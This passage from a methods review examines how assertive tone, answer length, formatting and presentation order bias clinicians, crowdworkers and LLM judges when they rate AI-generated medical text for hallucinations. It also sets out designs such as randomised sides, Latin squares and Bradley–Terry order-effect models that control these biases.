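The authoritative texts had the most errors, but the workers reported the fewest in them. Ranking the three styles by the workers' reports would have reversed their actual order of accuracy.

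The researchers' rates are rough because they checked only about 60 texts in each style, and they weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. The texts written in an unsure tone were also shorter, so they had less room for errors. But the workers noticed so few of the errors in the authoritative texts that the effect of tone is probably real.

Texts that seemed more assertive also received higher overall quality ratings (correlation 0.68), though this may be because better texts sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than a refusal to answer did.

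These raters were not clinicians, and they gave scores instead of choosing. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with clinicians, who know more but may also have less time to look things up. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) is the closest study in subject matter. It showed 115 members of the public 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and fever. Tone made little difference, but inaccurate advice scored about two points lower than accurate advice for trust on a seven-point scale.

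This is only weak evidence against the earlier result. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it was supposed to sound tentative, so the study may hardly have varied tone. Denecke and Gabarron didn't vary tone and accuracy independently, and everyone saw the conversations in the same order. Despite the overall effect of accuracy, for each piece of inaccurate advice, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that it was accurate.

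Clinicians miss errors as well, and sometimes let them pass. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited drafted answers to patients said they often left a draft alone if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have given different advice.

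Light editing is a poor sign of safety. Small and colleagues asked trainee physicians to revise summaries of hospital stays drafted by a model or by physicians. The trainees changed 31.5% of the text in the model's drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' drafts, which Small and colleagues took as a sign that the model's drafts were better. But senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The trainees may have changed less of the model's drafts because they read well.

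### Longer answers and bold text

Like the physicians in the OpenEvidence study, clinicians using MOOVE tended to choose the longer answer. Elhassan and colleagues consider this a bias, partly because longer answers failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for shorter ones. Those rates seem inconsistent with the paper's main table, in which no model failed more than 18.0% of the time. Longer answers may also have come from harder cases, so the comparison doesn't show that length itself is associated with harm.

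Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, looked at length and formatting together. On the researchers' website, clinicians asked their own questions and voted on answers from two anonymous models, or chose a tie or rejected both. Across 1,571 votes, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804. But once the researchers accounted for formatting, citations and which model had written the answer, length had no clear effect. Answers with more bold text did better, and those with more lists did slightly worse. Adjusting for all these factors barely changed the models' overall ranking, though the top two swapped places.

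Clinicians explained 153 of their votes. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Clinicians who didn't mention accuracy may still have cared about it, since they had no reason to bring it up if both answers seemed correct.

The time clinicians took is more worrying. Two answers of typical length total over 8,000 characters and take roughly five minutes to read, but clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds evaluating a pair. Some may have started reading while the answers were still appearing on the screen. Even so, many must have skimmed, and someone skimming will notice headings and bold text before a wrong dose late in the answer. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may favour answers that are persuasive but incorrect.

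A link between style and votes doesn't prove bias, because style may also be a real sign of quality. Bold text, for example, might help a doctor find the dose. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a public French website where people compare chatbots, found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently linked to votes. It also notes that an earlier analysis of this kind couldn't determine whether style was distorting people's judgment or reflecting real quality.

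Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting the same wrong dose in a plain version and a well-formatted version of one clinical note, then measuring how often clinicians notice it in each. Clinicians should catch the error more often in the formatted note if formatting helps them read, and less often if it mainly makes the note look trustworthy.

Replacing choices with grades wouldn't necessarily remove the effect of length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models judging medical answers gave longer answers better ranks and scores. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a 0.59 rise in its score. Human raters could also give a long answer credit for effort.

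### Checking safety first, then asking for preferences

Preferences are still useful for choosing between systems that have passed a safety check. A limit of 2% on notes with a dangerous error would rule out Scribe X, which has 3%, before anyone could prefer it for its writing. Among the scribes that pass, clinicians' preferences are a good guide to which one they will find easiest to use, which matters because they have to read and correct the notes every day.

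Researchers can also ask for a preference about safety alone. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians reported moderate to high confidence when they compared answers for safety, and much lower confidence when they compared how well the answers justified their advice. This suggests that they found the question about safety easier to answer, though it doesn't show that their judgments were right.

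Researchers who want an overall preference have another reason to ask clinicians to mark hallucinations before choosing. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked a text for specific errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely. Marking errors would take longer than 55 seconds, but clinicians would have read both notes before choosing.

Clinicians' reasons for rejecting a text can be more useful than their votes. In some MedArena comments, clinicians pointed out a hallucinated finding or a reference that didn't exist, and one wrote that both answers were wrong. A hospital that collects such comments can check each reported error against the source and grade its severity.

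## How presentation order changes human judgments

A clinician may judge Note A differently if they read Note B first. Researchers call this an order effect, a change in judgment that comes from where or when a text appears rather than from its content.

A rater's judgment of a text can depend separately on which side of the screen the text is on, whether the rater reads it first or second, and when it appears in the session. Screen side and reading order don't always match, because some people read the right-hand text first. Most studies record only the position on the screen, so they can't distinguish a habit of clicking the left-hand button from an effect of reading one text first.

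Order could affect severity judgments in several ways.

| Possible cause | Likely effect on severity judgments | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The first text sets the standard for the second | Small errors look worse after a clean note | Experiments with simple sensations, such as vibrations |
| The later text is fresher in memory | The second note has more influence on the choice | Experiments with simple sensations |
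| The rater knows the source better by the second note | The rater finds more errors in the second note | Inference only |
| A bad text makes the next one look better | A false allergy looks mild after a fatal overdose | Experiments with visual patterns |
| Tired raters check less | Notes late in the session look safer | Inference only |

Raters have to find a hallucination before they can judge it, so knowing the source better by the second note could matter a lot. Suppose two notes each contain one equally serious error, and a rater catches 60% of errors in the first note they read and 80% in the second. The rater will catch only the second note's error in 32% of pairs and only the first note's in 12%. If they split the other 56% evenly, they will pick the second note as worse 60% of the time.

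### Lifted weights and other simple comparisons

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation, observed that the order in which people lifted two weights affected how they compared them. *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* notes that researchers have since found the same kind of error, called the time-order error, with loudness, brightness and taste. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, call the error positive when people overestimate the first stimulus relative to the second, and negative when they underestimate it.

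Thurstone's model, in its simple form, has no place for this error. It predicts that two equally severe notes will split raters evenly whichever comes first. Hellström's model adds a reference level, which is roughly what the person has come to expect. Each stimulus is blended with this level, and the two blends can have different proportions. For two equal stimuli, the perceived difference (first minus second) is

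d = u(s2 − s1)(ψr − ψ) + b

where ψ is the true magnitude of both stimuli, ψr is the reference level, s1 and s2 are the weights that the person gives to the first and second stimulus, u sets the scale, and b is a bias towards one answer.

Suppose the reference level for severity is 2, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, u is 1 and there is no bias. If both notes have a severity of 4, d is 0.2 × (2 − 4), or −0.4, so the second note seems worse. With random errors as in the earlier examples (σ = 1), about 61% of raters would pick it. If both notes have a severity of 1, d is +0.2 and the first seems worse. The same rater could therefore tend to pick the second of two dangerous notes but the first of two harmless ones, and an average across all pairs might show almost no order effect.

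Memory may explain why the second stimulus often gets more weight. In an experiment with vibrations, *Prior and Present Evidence* interprets the time-order error as the memory of the first vibration drifting towards the average of the set. *Duration estimates within a modality are integrated sub-optimally* similarly finds that memory of the first duration becomes less precise, so people rely more on what they expected. This should affect ratings of clinical notes less, because a rater can reread a note, although a physician who has just read two long discharge summaries may not.

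Psychologists disagree about how much of the error comes from perception and how much from bias in answering. When some researchers asked whether the first stimulus was greater, instead of whether the second was, the error hardly changed, which is hard to explain if people simply favour one response. Hellström and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from perception and thought, but that some bias in answering is also likely, especially when people have to guess.

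### Forcing a choice doesn't remove the bias

In a two-interval forced choice, a person sees or hears two intervals in succession and says which one contained a signal, such as a faint tone. Many researchers have treated this method as unbiased. *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures* (Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney, 2008) tests that assumption by reanalysing 17 experiments from three laboratories. It also reports a new experiment comparing the forced choice with two successive yes-or-no decisions that had the same timing.

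They found little evidence for the common assumptions that the forced-choice method is unbiased and that it doesn't change how well people detect the signal. Detecting a faint tone is different from spotting a false allergy in clinical text, but the result undermines the general argument that people have no reason to favour either position when they must pick one.

*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalyses published data and describes order effects as "strong and prevalent". It explains them by proposing that people are sometimes undecided and, when forced to guess, lean towards one answer. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) models this indecision as a zone of indifference around zero difference, where the two intervals seem too similar to tell apart.

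This explanation is worrying for studies of hallucinations, where many pairs contain no errors. In the earlier example of 90 pairs of notes, 60 pairs were clean, and Scribe X had the worse hallucination in 24 of the other 30. Suppose raters who can't see a difference pick the left-hand note as worse 60% of the time. If X's notes are always on the left, X is rated worse in 60 of the 90 pairs (67%). If they are always on the right, X is rated worse in only 48 (53%). With a tie option, careful raters would call the clean pairs equal, and X would be rated worse in 24 pairs and better in 6, whichever side its notes were on. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* also recommends letting people say they are undecided.

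### Experiments that swapped the texts

The most direct way to test for order effects in judgments of texts is to show people the same pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this with 75 online workers. Each worker was given 15 pairs of chatbot answers to one question, judged each pair twice, once in each order, and had to choose the more coherent answer. The instructions told workers to open System A's answer before System B's, so screen position and reading order varied together.

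With each pair shown in both orders, workers picked the same position both times, and therefore different answers, in 20% of pairs. This figure appears to count only the position they repeated more often, since the study reports the language model's result that way. Picking at random would give about 25% for each position.

A repeated position doesn't prove bias, because someone who is merely inconsistent will also sometimes pick the same position twice. Inconsistency alone should produce about as many repeats of the first position as of the second. Bias shows up in the difference between them:

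share of choices for the first position = 50% + (first both times − second both times) / 2

If workers repeated each position in 20% of pairs, there was no overall bias. If they repeated one position in 20% of pairs and never repeated the other, the favoured position got 60% of all choices. Its true share could be anywhere between 50% and 60%, so the effect may have been trivial or substantial. Workers may also have remembered some pairs, which would have made their answers more consistent.

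A larger study, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), found that order had little effect. Workers in India compared answers from 30 language models in ten Indian languages, and a quarter of the questions were about health. Each model appeared equally often as Response A and Response B. The researchers repeated about 2,000 pairs with the answers swapped, and on average the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. At that rate, position can't have moved the average share of wins by more than about five percentage points.

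This is reassuring, but order had less chance to affect these judgments than it would in a forced choice between two good clinical notes. Workers could declare a tie, and the researchers took the majority verdict of three people, which hides some individual inconsistency. Some of the answers were gibberish, so many choices were probably easy. The workers also weren't clinicians checking a note against a transcript.

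### Why the second response won more often in HelpSteer2-Preference

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed raters a request and two chatbot responses. The raters first scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to stop them from "sitting-on-the-fence" and make them look closely at small differences.

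Three to five people judged most pairs. For each pair, the researchers took the three most similar preferences and removed the pair if even those were far apart. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. About 22% of the remaining pairs had no overall preference, although no individual had been able to choose "equal".

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 3.7 points |
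| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 1.4 points |
| Preferred overall | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 points |
| Higher helpfulness score | 33.9% | 39.3% | 5.4 points |

Response 2 won about 53% of the more than 7,000 pairs that had a winner, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, where an order effect should be strongest because raters have fewer other reasons to choose one response over the other.

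But the same pattern could appear if Response 2 was better on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often than Response 1. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of the time, regardless of position. If it wrote Response 2 in two-thirds of the pairs, Response 2 would win 53% of them without any order effect. A small advantage in quality would also produce mostly slight preferences.

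Their other explanation is that the response people read later made a stronger impression. The helpfulness scores also favour Response 2, but they can't show which explanation is right. Raters could see both responses when they gave the scores, so order could have affected the scores as well as the choices.

If a computer had randomly assigned each response to a position, the stronger model would have been in each position about equally often, and the 5.1-point gap would almost certainly be an order effect. Without random assignment, the true effect could be zero or larger than 5.1 points. For example, if the stronger models wrote Response 1 more often, the gap would understate how much raters favoured the second position.

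### Independent ratings also have an order

Showing one note at a time removes the effect of left or right placement, but raters still read the notes in some order. The rater in the earlier example catches 60% of errors in the first note and 80% in the second. If each error scores 4 when the rater spots it and 1 when they miss it, errors in the first note will average 2.8 and errors in the second 3.4, even though they are equally serious. This could happen whenever the same person separately rates two notes about the same visit.

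Earlier items can also influence judgments of unrelated ones. *Laws of concatenated perception* describes experiments in which people judged the tilt of striped patterns. Their judgments were biased away from the pattern they had just seen but towards the decision they had just made. If severity ratings work in the same way, a physician who has just given a fatal overdose a 5 might find a false allergy mild by comparison, but might also lean towards another high score. The two biases could partly cancel out, so a small overall effect wouldn't mean that earlier notes had no influence.

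A table in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* reports results from a task in which people had to say which of two intervals contained a target. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On average they favoured neither interval, but their choices varied with the previous trial. After correctly answering "second", they chose the second interval again about 60% of the time, compared with about 46% after wrongly answering "second".

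Clinicians rarely learn whether their last rating was right, so this exact pattern is unlikely in a study of clinical notes. It still suggests that when people can't tell two things apart, their recent answers can influence the next one. Reporting how often raters picked each position would not reveal this influence, because the preferences balance out over the session.

The evidence in this section comes from simple visual and perceptual tasks. A detailed severity scale might protect ratings of clinical notes from order effects, but it wouldn't help a rater too tired to notice the error.

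### Automatic judges are easier to test

Researchers can show a language model the same pair in both orders without its first answer affecting its second. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRIMEAPE* with 12 models and pairs of responses in seven languages, allowing ties. On average, the models picked whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0% of judgments and whichever came second in 4.2%, a clear bias towards the first position.

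The models differed widely from one another. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, picked the first position both times in 45.7% of judgments, compared with 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second position. On truthfulness, the criterion closest to hallucination, the averages were 13.1% for the first position and 2.4% for the second.

The people in the same study preferred Response A in 58% to 64% of untied judgments on every criterion except safety. They saw each pair in only one order, so, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, this preference could reflect a strong bias towards the first position or better responses in that position. The percentages therefore don't establish whether people or models were more biased.

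Forced choice can make automatic judges very unstable. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs each. When the models couldn't answer "equal", swapping the order of the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Models may also be more likely than people to choose between two texts when both are flawed. In the study by Watts and colleagues, people who had marked both answers as hallucinated still chose one of them in 53% of comparisons, while GPT-4 did so in 87%. Position could easily decide the choice in those comparisons.

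### How little is known about clinicians

None of these experiments measured how order affects clinicians' judgments of hallucinations. Evidence from other tasks suggests that an effect is likely when two notes are hard to tell apart, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the effect's size or even direction.

Presentation order could affect clinicians less than other raters because clinicians can check each statement against the source. A physician who spots a false allergy in one of two notes will probably rate that note as worse whichever side of the screen it is on. But clinicians who skim, or who compare two error-free notes with no tie option, may be as susceptible to order as other raters.

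Golchini and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues both randomised the order, which makes the comparison between systems fairer. But randomising doesn't show how large the order effect was unless the researchers also report how often each position won.

Most clinical studies are too small to measure a modest effect precisely. With 200 forced choices, the share of choices going to the first position has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A study of that size would usually miss a shift from 50% to 53%, the size of the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference. Detecting such a shift reliably would take about 1,800 choices. Hospitals could reach that number by pooling results from studies that had already randomised the order.

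## Randomising and balancing the order of presentation

Raters may always favour one position a little, but researchers can stop the same scribe from benefiting every time by varying which text comes first, either at random or according to a plan.

### Choosing sides for each pair

The simplest method is to flip a coin for every pair of notes to decide whether Scribe X's or Scribe Y's goes on the left. Over many studies, neither scribe gains an advantage from its position, whichever side raters favour.

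But a hospital usually runs only one study, and its coin flips may come out uneven. With n pairs, the number with X on the left has a standard deviation of √n/2. For 40 pairs this is about 3, or 8% of the pairs, and roughly a quarter of such studies will have a split of 24 to 16 or worse. For 1,000 pairs it is about 16, or 1.6% of the pairs.

To get an exact balance, a researcher can write "X left" on 20 cards and "X right" on another 20, then shuffle them. Strict alternation also splits the pairs evenly, but a physician who recognised X's style in a few notes could work out the pattern and know who wrote the rest.

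Suppose the two scribes are equally bad and raters pick the left-hand note as worse 60% of the time. If X's note is on the left in 24 of 40 pairs, X should be rated worse in 52% of pairs instead of 50%. If raters pick the left-hand note 80% of the time, this rises to 56%. These errors are small compared with the margin of error for 40 pairs, which is about 15 percentage points and already allows for chance imbalances in the order. Exact balance is worthwhile because it takes no extra work, but it won't make a study of 40 pairs precise.

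Researchers should also balance the sides for each rater. The 21 physicians in the study by Golchini and colleagues judged between one and ten pairs each. If a coin flip decides the sides for each of ten pairs, there is an 11% chance that one system will appear on the same side at least eight times. If this happens to a physician who strongly favours the left, they will seem to prefer whichever system appeared there more often.

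Automatic judges also benefit most from balancing when their position bias is strong. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that pick a grade from a list, and varied the list's order. With the same number of judgments, the judges' grades matched human grades better with balanced orders than with a fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons. The other four were inconclusive.

### Showing every pair in both orders

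Even when the order is balanced across the whole study, each pair still appears in only one order. If a physician picks the left-hand note as worse, we don't know whether they would have picked the same note if it had been on the right.

One solution is to show each pair of notes to two physicians, with the sides swapped for the second. Many studies already use two raters to measure agreement, so this needn't take any extra time. But if the two physicians pick different notes, the reason could be position or a difference in their standards. Researchers can separate these effects only by looking at many pairs.

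Showing both orders to the same physician removes the differences between people, but the physician may remember the first judgment. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested only language models for position bias because human raters might remember the texts or their earlier judgments. Memory would usually make an order effect look smaller, since someone who remembers choosing the note with the false allergy will probably choose it again. Leaving a gap between the two judgments helps. Kocaman and colleagues waited two weeks before repeating their comparisons, although a physician might remember an error as serious as a fatal overdose for much longer.

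Memory of earlier answers doesn't affect repeat tests of language models. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), repeating an identical request changed an automatic judge's choice between two political statements only 1.4% of the time. Swapping the order of the statements changed the choice 8.8% of the time in one set of comparisons and 8.5% in another, so order caused most of the changes. The judge leaned towards the second statement in the first set but hardly leaned either way in the other. Order effects can depend on the question, so a hospital that finds no order effect for discharge summaries should still check for one in visit notes.

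It is useful to know which pairs get the opposite verdict when the order is reversed. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses automatic judges to compare research ideas, declares a winner only if the same idea wins in both orders, and reports the remaining pairs separately as unresolved. A hospital could send such pairs to a third physician, or treat the two notes as about equally severe.

### Latin squares for longer sequences

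Four notes can appear in 24 orders, which is too many for most studies. A Latin square uses only four and puts each scribe's note in each position once. Here is one for scribes W, X, Y and Z.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| Physician 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| Physician 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| Physician 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

This square is also balanced, meaning that each scribe comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Rotating the letters (WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX, ZWXY) also gives a Latin square, but X then comes directly after W in three of the four orders. If W makes terrible mistakes, X's mistakes will seem mild by comparison in those orders. With three or five scribes, this balance takes twice as many orders as scribes.

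The same problem arises when raters compare pairs, because one pair can affect how they judge the next. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997), a statistics thesis, reviews schedules that balance which item comes first and even out carry-over effects between comparisons.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used a balanced Latin square in a much larger study. Each of 47 people graded ten models' answers to 62 questions on a five-point scale, comparing each answer with an expert's. The questions covered subjects from mathematics to professional knowledge. Before starting, participants practised on five questions and had to agree with expert grades at least 80% of the time. The researchers told them to grade no more than 60 answers per session, so the 620 answers took at least 11 sessions,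 and most people needed about a month.

The session limit should reduce tiredness, while the Latin square only spreads its effects evenly across the models. This balancing makes the comparison between models fair, but the grades can still be wrong. In the earlier example, equally serious errors averaged 2.8 for severity in the first note a rater read and 3.4 in the second. If each scribe comes first half of the time, both average 3.1 and look safer than they are, because every error deserved a 4. A hospital checking notes against a fixed safety requirement therefore needs the session limits and practice cases as well as the balanced order.

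### A model with an order effect

Researchers can also estimate how much position matters. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies the score of whichever item comes first by a constant. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the example of taste tests, in which people may prefer a product just because they tried it first.

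In logistic form, δ is the difference between the two systems' scores on the logarithmic scale, and γ is the advantage of coming first. The chance that a rater picks A is

σ(δ + γ) if A is first, and σ(δ − γ) if A is second

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). (In the earlier formulas, σ was a standard deviation.) If raters are picking the worse note, a positive γ means that coming first makes a note more likely to seem worse. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes α/2 where this formula has γ, so the same effect looks twice as large in his notation.

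The table shows how often raters would pick Scribe X as worse than Scribe Y.

| | X always first | X always second | Half and half | No order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0, γ = 0.3 | 57.4% | 42.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| δ = 0.4, γ = 0.3 | 66.8% | 52.5% | 59.7% | 59.9% |
| δ = 0.4, γ = 1.5 | 87.0% | 25.0% | 56.0% | 59.9% |

In the first row, the scribes are equally bad, but if X always comes first, raters pick it as worse 57.4% of the time. A study with 350 comparisons then has about an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant difference.

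In the second row, X really is worse, and balanced presentation gives almost the same result as no order effect. The two figures differ slightly because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so X gains slightly less from coming first than it loses from coming second. In the third row, a very strong order effect makes this difference noticeable.

To recover δ and γ from the second row, a researcher converts 66.8% and 52.5% to log-odds, which are 0.7 and 0.1. δ is their average, 0.4, and γ is half their difference, 0.3. If X had always come first, the researcher would have only the 66.8%, which fits δ = 0.7 with no order effect as well as it fits δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.3.

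With more than two systems, a computer fits the scores as in the earlier example with three scribes. Butler and Whelan explain that the computer also adjusts the order effect until the predicted number of wins for the first position matches the observed number. According to *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024), analysts usually include the effect as an intercept, and the free software described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) can do this.

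The model assumes that γ is the same for every pair. Glickman questions this assumption for chess, where White moves first and a strong player may make better use of the advantage. His data from master-level games only weakly supported this idea, but showed much more clearly that stronger players draw more often. His model lets both the order effect and the chance of a tie vary with the average strength of the two players.

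A similar model might suit clinical notes, with severity in place of strength. In the earlier example based on Hellström's model, the order effect changed direction between harmless and dangerous notes, and a single γ would not capture this change. Butler and Whelan describe an alternative that gives each item one score for when it comes first and another for when it comes second. This could show whether coming second lowers the scores of long notes more than those of short ones, but it doubles the number of scores to estimate.

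### Choices that ignore the texts

Some choices may depend on position alone, because the rater is tired or can't see any difference. Suppose this is true of 30% of choices, and that in the other 70%, raters pick X as worse 80% of the time. If the sides are balanced, X gets half of the choices based on position, so its total is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

X still comes out as worse, but by less, and a study would need about twice as many comparisons to detect the difference.

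*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which language models choose between texts by people and texts by other models. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, it appears to prefer model-written text only 58% of the time, even when every pair is shown in both orders.

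This dilution can make comparisons misleading when it affects some results more than others. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed data from a later version of the same study, in which Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions by a person and by a language model. Llama picked the model's description 63% of the time when it had written that description itself, and about 83% of the time when another model had. Presentation order made its preference for its own writing look weaker, because order decided 72% of the choices involving its own descriptions and only 26% of the others. Among products for which Llama made the same choice in both orders, it picked the model's description slightly more often when the description was its own. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial so that researchers can model the effect.

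In the scribe example, 80% may not be the "true" preference. If raters chose by position because both notes were clean, they had no preference in those pairs, and 80% describes only the pairs in which they saw a difference. Raters who were rushing, however, might have picked X 80% of the time in the other pairs too if they had read them properly. A tie option would help to distinguish these cases.

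### Reporting results by position

If raters pick X as worse in 60% of balanced comparisons, they may have picked it 60% of the time on each side, which suggests a stable preference. Or they may have picked it 90% of the time when it was on the left and 30% when it was on the right, which suggests a large position effect. Readers can't tell which happened unless the researchers report the rate for each side.

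In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) checked whether a translation's position on the screen affected its score. Professional translators scored up to four translations on one screen, in shuffled order, and the scores differed very little between positions. However, translations scored slightly lower when a stronger one was on the same screen. Shuffling positions can't correct for this, so researchers who show outputs from only some of the systems at a time should also vary which systems appear together.

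Some analysts balance their data afterwards by adding a mirrored copy of every comparison, with the two texts and the answer swapped. This hides an order effect without removing it. Suppose text X is on the left in all 100 pairs and raters pick it as worse 58 times. The mirrored copies add 100 rows with X on the right, and X is again marked as worse in 58 of them. The left-hand text is then marked as worse in exactly 100 of the 200 rows, so there would appear to be no position effect whatever the raters chose.

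X still has 58% of the choices, but doubling the rows makes this look more certain than it is. The margin of error for 100 choices is about 10 percentage points, so 58% could easily be chance. An analyst who treats the 200 rows as separate judgments will calculate a margin of 7 points and call the result significant. Actually collecting judgments in both orders is different because the rater can answer differently the second time. Even then, *What Proves You Wrong* counts each pair only once, because the two judgments of a pair aren't independent.

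### A position check with four doctors

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, checked for a position effect among clinicians. They trained a small language model to answer questions about hospital patients, such as whether to change a drug dose. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors compared its answers with those of two other small models and GPT-5. The answers appeared side by side without the models' names, and the doctors could call a tie. For each comparison, the software randomised the sides and recorded which model's answer was on each.

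Excluding ties, the surgeons picked the left-hand answer in 52.5% of 158 votes and the family doctors in 54.8% of 272. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. The combined figure is 54.0%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true share could be 50% or as high as 59%. A share of 59% would be a larger effect than the possible one in HelpSteer2-Preference.

The check also seems to leave out the votes most likely to show an effect. Its vote counts match the numbers of comparisons in which both doctors in a specialty picked the same model. If two doctors saw a pair in opposite orders and both favoured the same position, they would have picked different models, and the check would have excluded their votes. The paper lists 156 comparisons on which the family doctors disagreed, more than the 136 on which they agreed. Repeating the check with all the votes would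 be easy, because the software stored the positions.

### What random sides leave unchanged

Randomising which side each answer appears on can't separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for a particular model. In the votes that Nagar and colleagues analysed, the surgeons picked the longer answer 98.7% of the time and the family doctors 77.9%. In the team's automatic tests, CLR-voyance's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000, so choosing the longer answer often also meant choosing CLR-voyance.

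When the family doctors compared CLR-voyance with GPT-5, they picked the longer answer only 37% of the time, so not all the doctors were simply choosing by length. The surgeons said they valued thoroughness because missing something could be negligent. But their median decision times were 13 and 19 seconds, too short to read 8,300 characters. They may already have read CLR-voyance's answer, which appeared in all three comparisons for each case.

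That repetition also means that, by the second comparison, a doctor could recognise the answer that had appeared in the first, whichever side it was on. A doctor who had already decided that it was good might just look for it again. Spreading the three comparisons over different sessions, or giving them to different doctors, would make this less likely.

A recognisable style causes a similar problem. The physicians who judged answers for Kocaman and colleagues worked for the company whose models were being compared with GPT-4o. The researchers shuffled the answers partly to stop the physicians from memorising each model's style. Shuffling prevents raters from identifying the company's answer by its position, but they can still notice stylistic habits, such as one model's frequent use of bullet points.

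Researchers can set a length limit or give all the texts the same layout. They can also add a term for length to the model, alongside γ, but this works only if each system sometimes writes the shorter text. Editing the texts could hide the fact that one scribe's notes are badly organised, which a hospital may want to know, and an editor could accidentally remove or add errors.

### Blinding and ordering are separate precautions

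A study can hide which scribe wrote each text without varying the order of the texts, or do the reverse. If the scribes' names are on the screen, randomising the sides won't stop a physician from favouring the scribe they use at work. If the names are hidden but X is always on the left, the physician may favour X because of its position.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) tested blinding. Five physicians first put real clinical questions to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, knowing which model they were using, and rated their satisfaction with the responses. They later submitted new questions and received four responses to each, three from the same models and one from a human researcher. The four responses had a similar layout, length and style, and the physicians didn't know the source of each. The median score for the models' responses was 4.0 out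 of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

This is weak evidence that blinding makes no difference, because the questions differed between the stages and physicians in the first stage could ask follow-up questions, which might have raised or lowered their satisfaction. Hiding the source also didn't make the physicians more sensitive to fabrication. About 65% of GPT-o1's citations didn't exist, yet this didn't appear to affect their satisfaction.

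The study provides no evidence about order effects. The physicians received all four responses at once, and the paper doesn't report whether their order was randomised. In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human responses as clearer and more reliable than the models' responses. If the human response was always in the same place, its position could explain part of that difference.

Aledhari and colleagues handled the ordering much more carefully, but their blinding was less secure. Participants had put all the questions to the ten models themselves and saved the answers. The researchers removed the models' names before grading, but someone who had copied an answer from a chatbot's website a few weeks earlier might still have recognised it. Having other people collect the answers would have prevented this.
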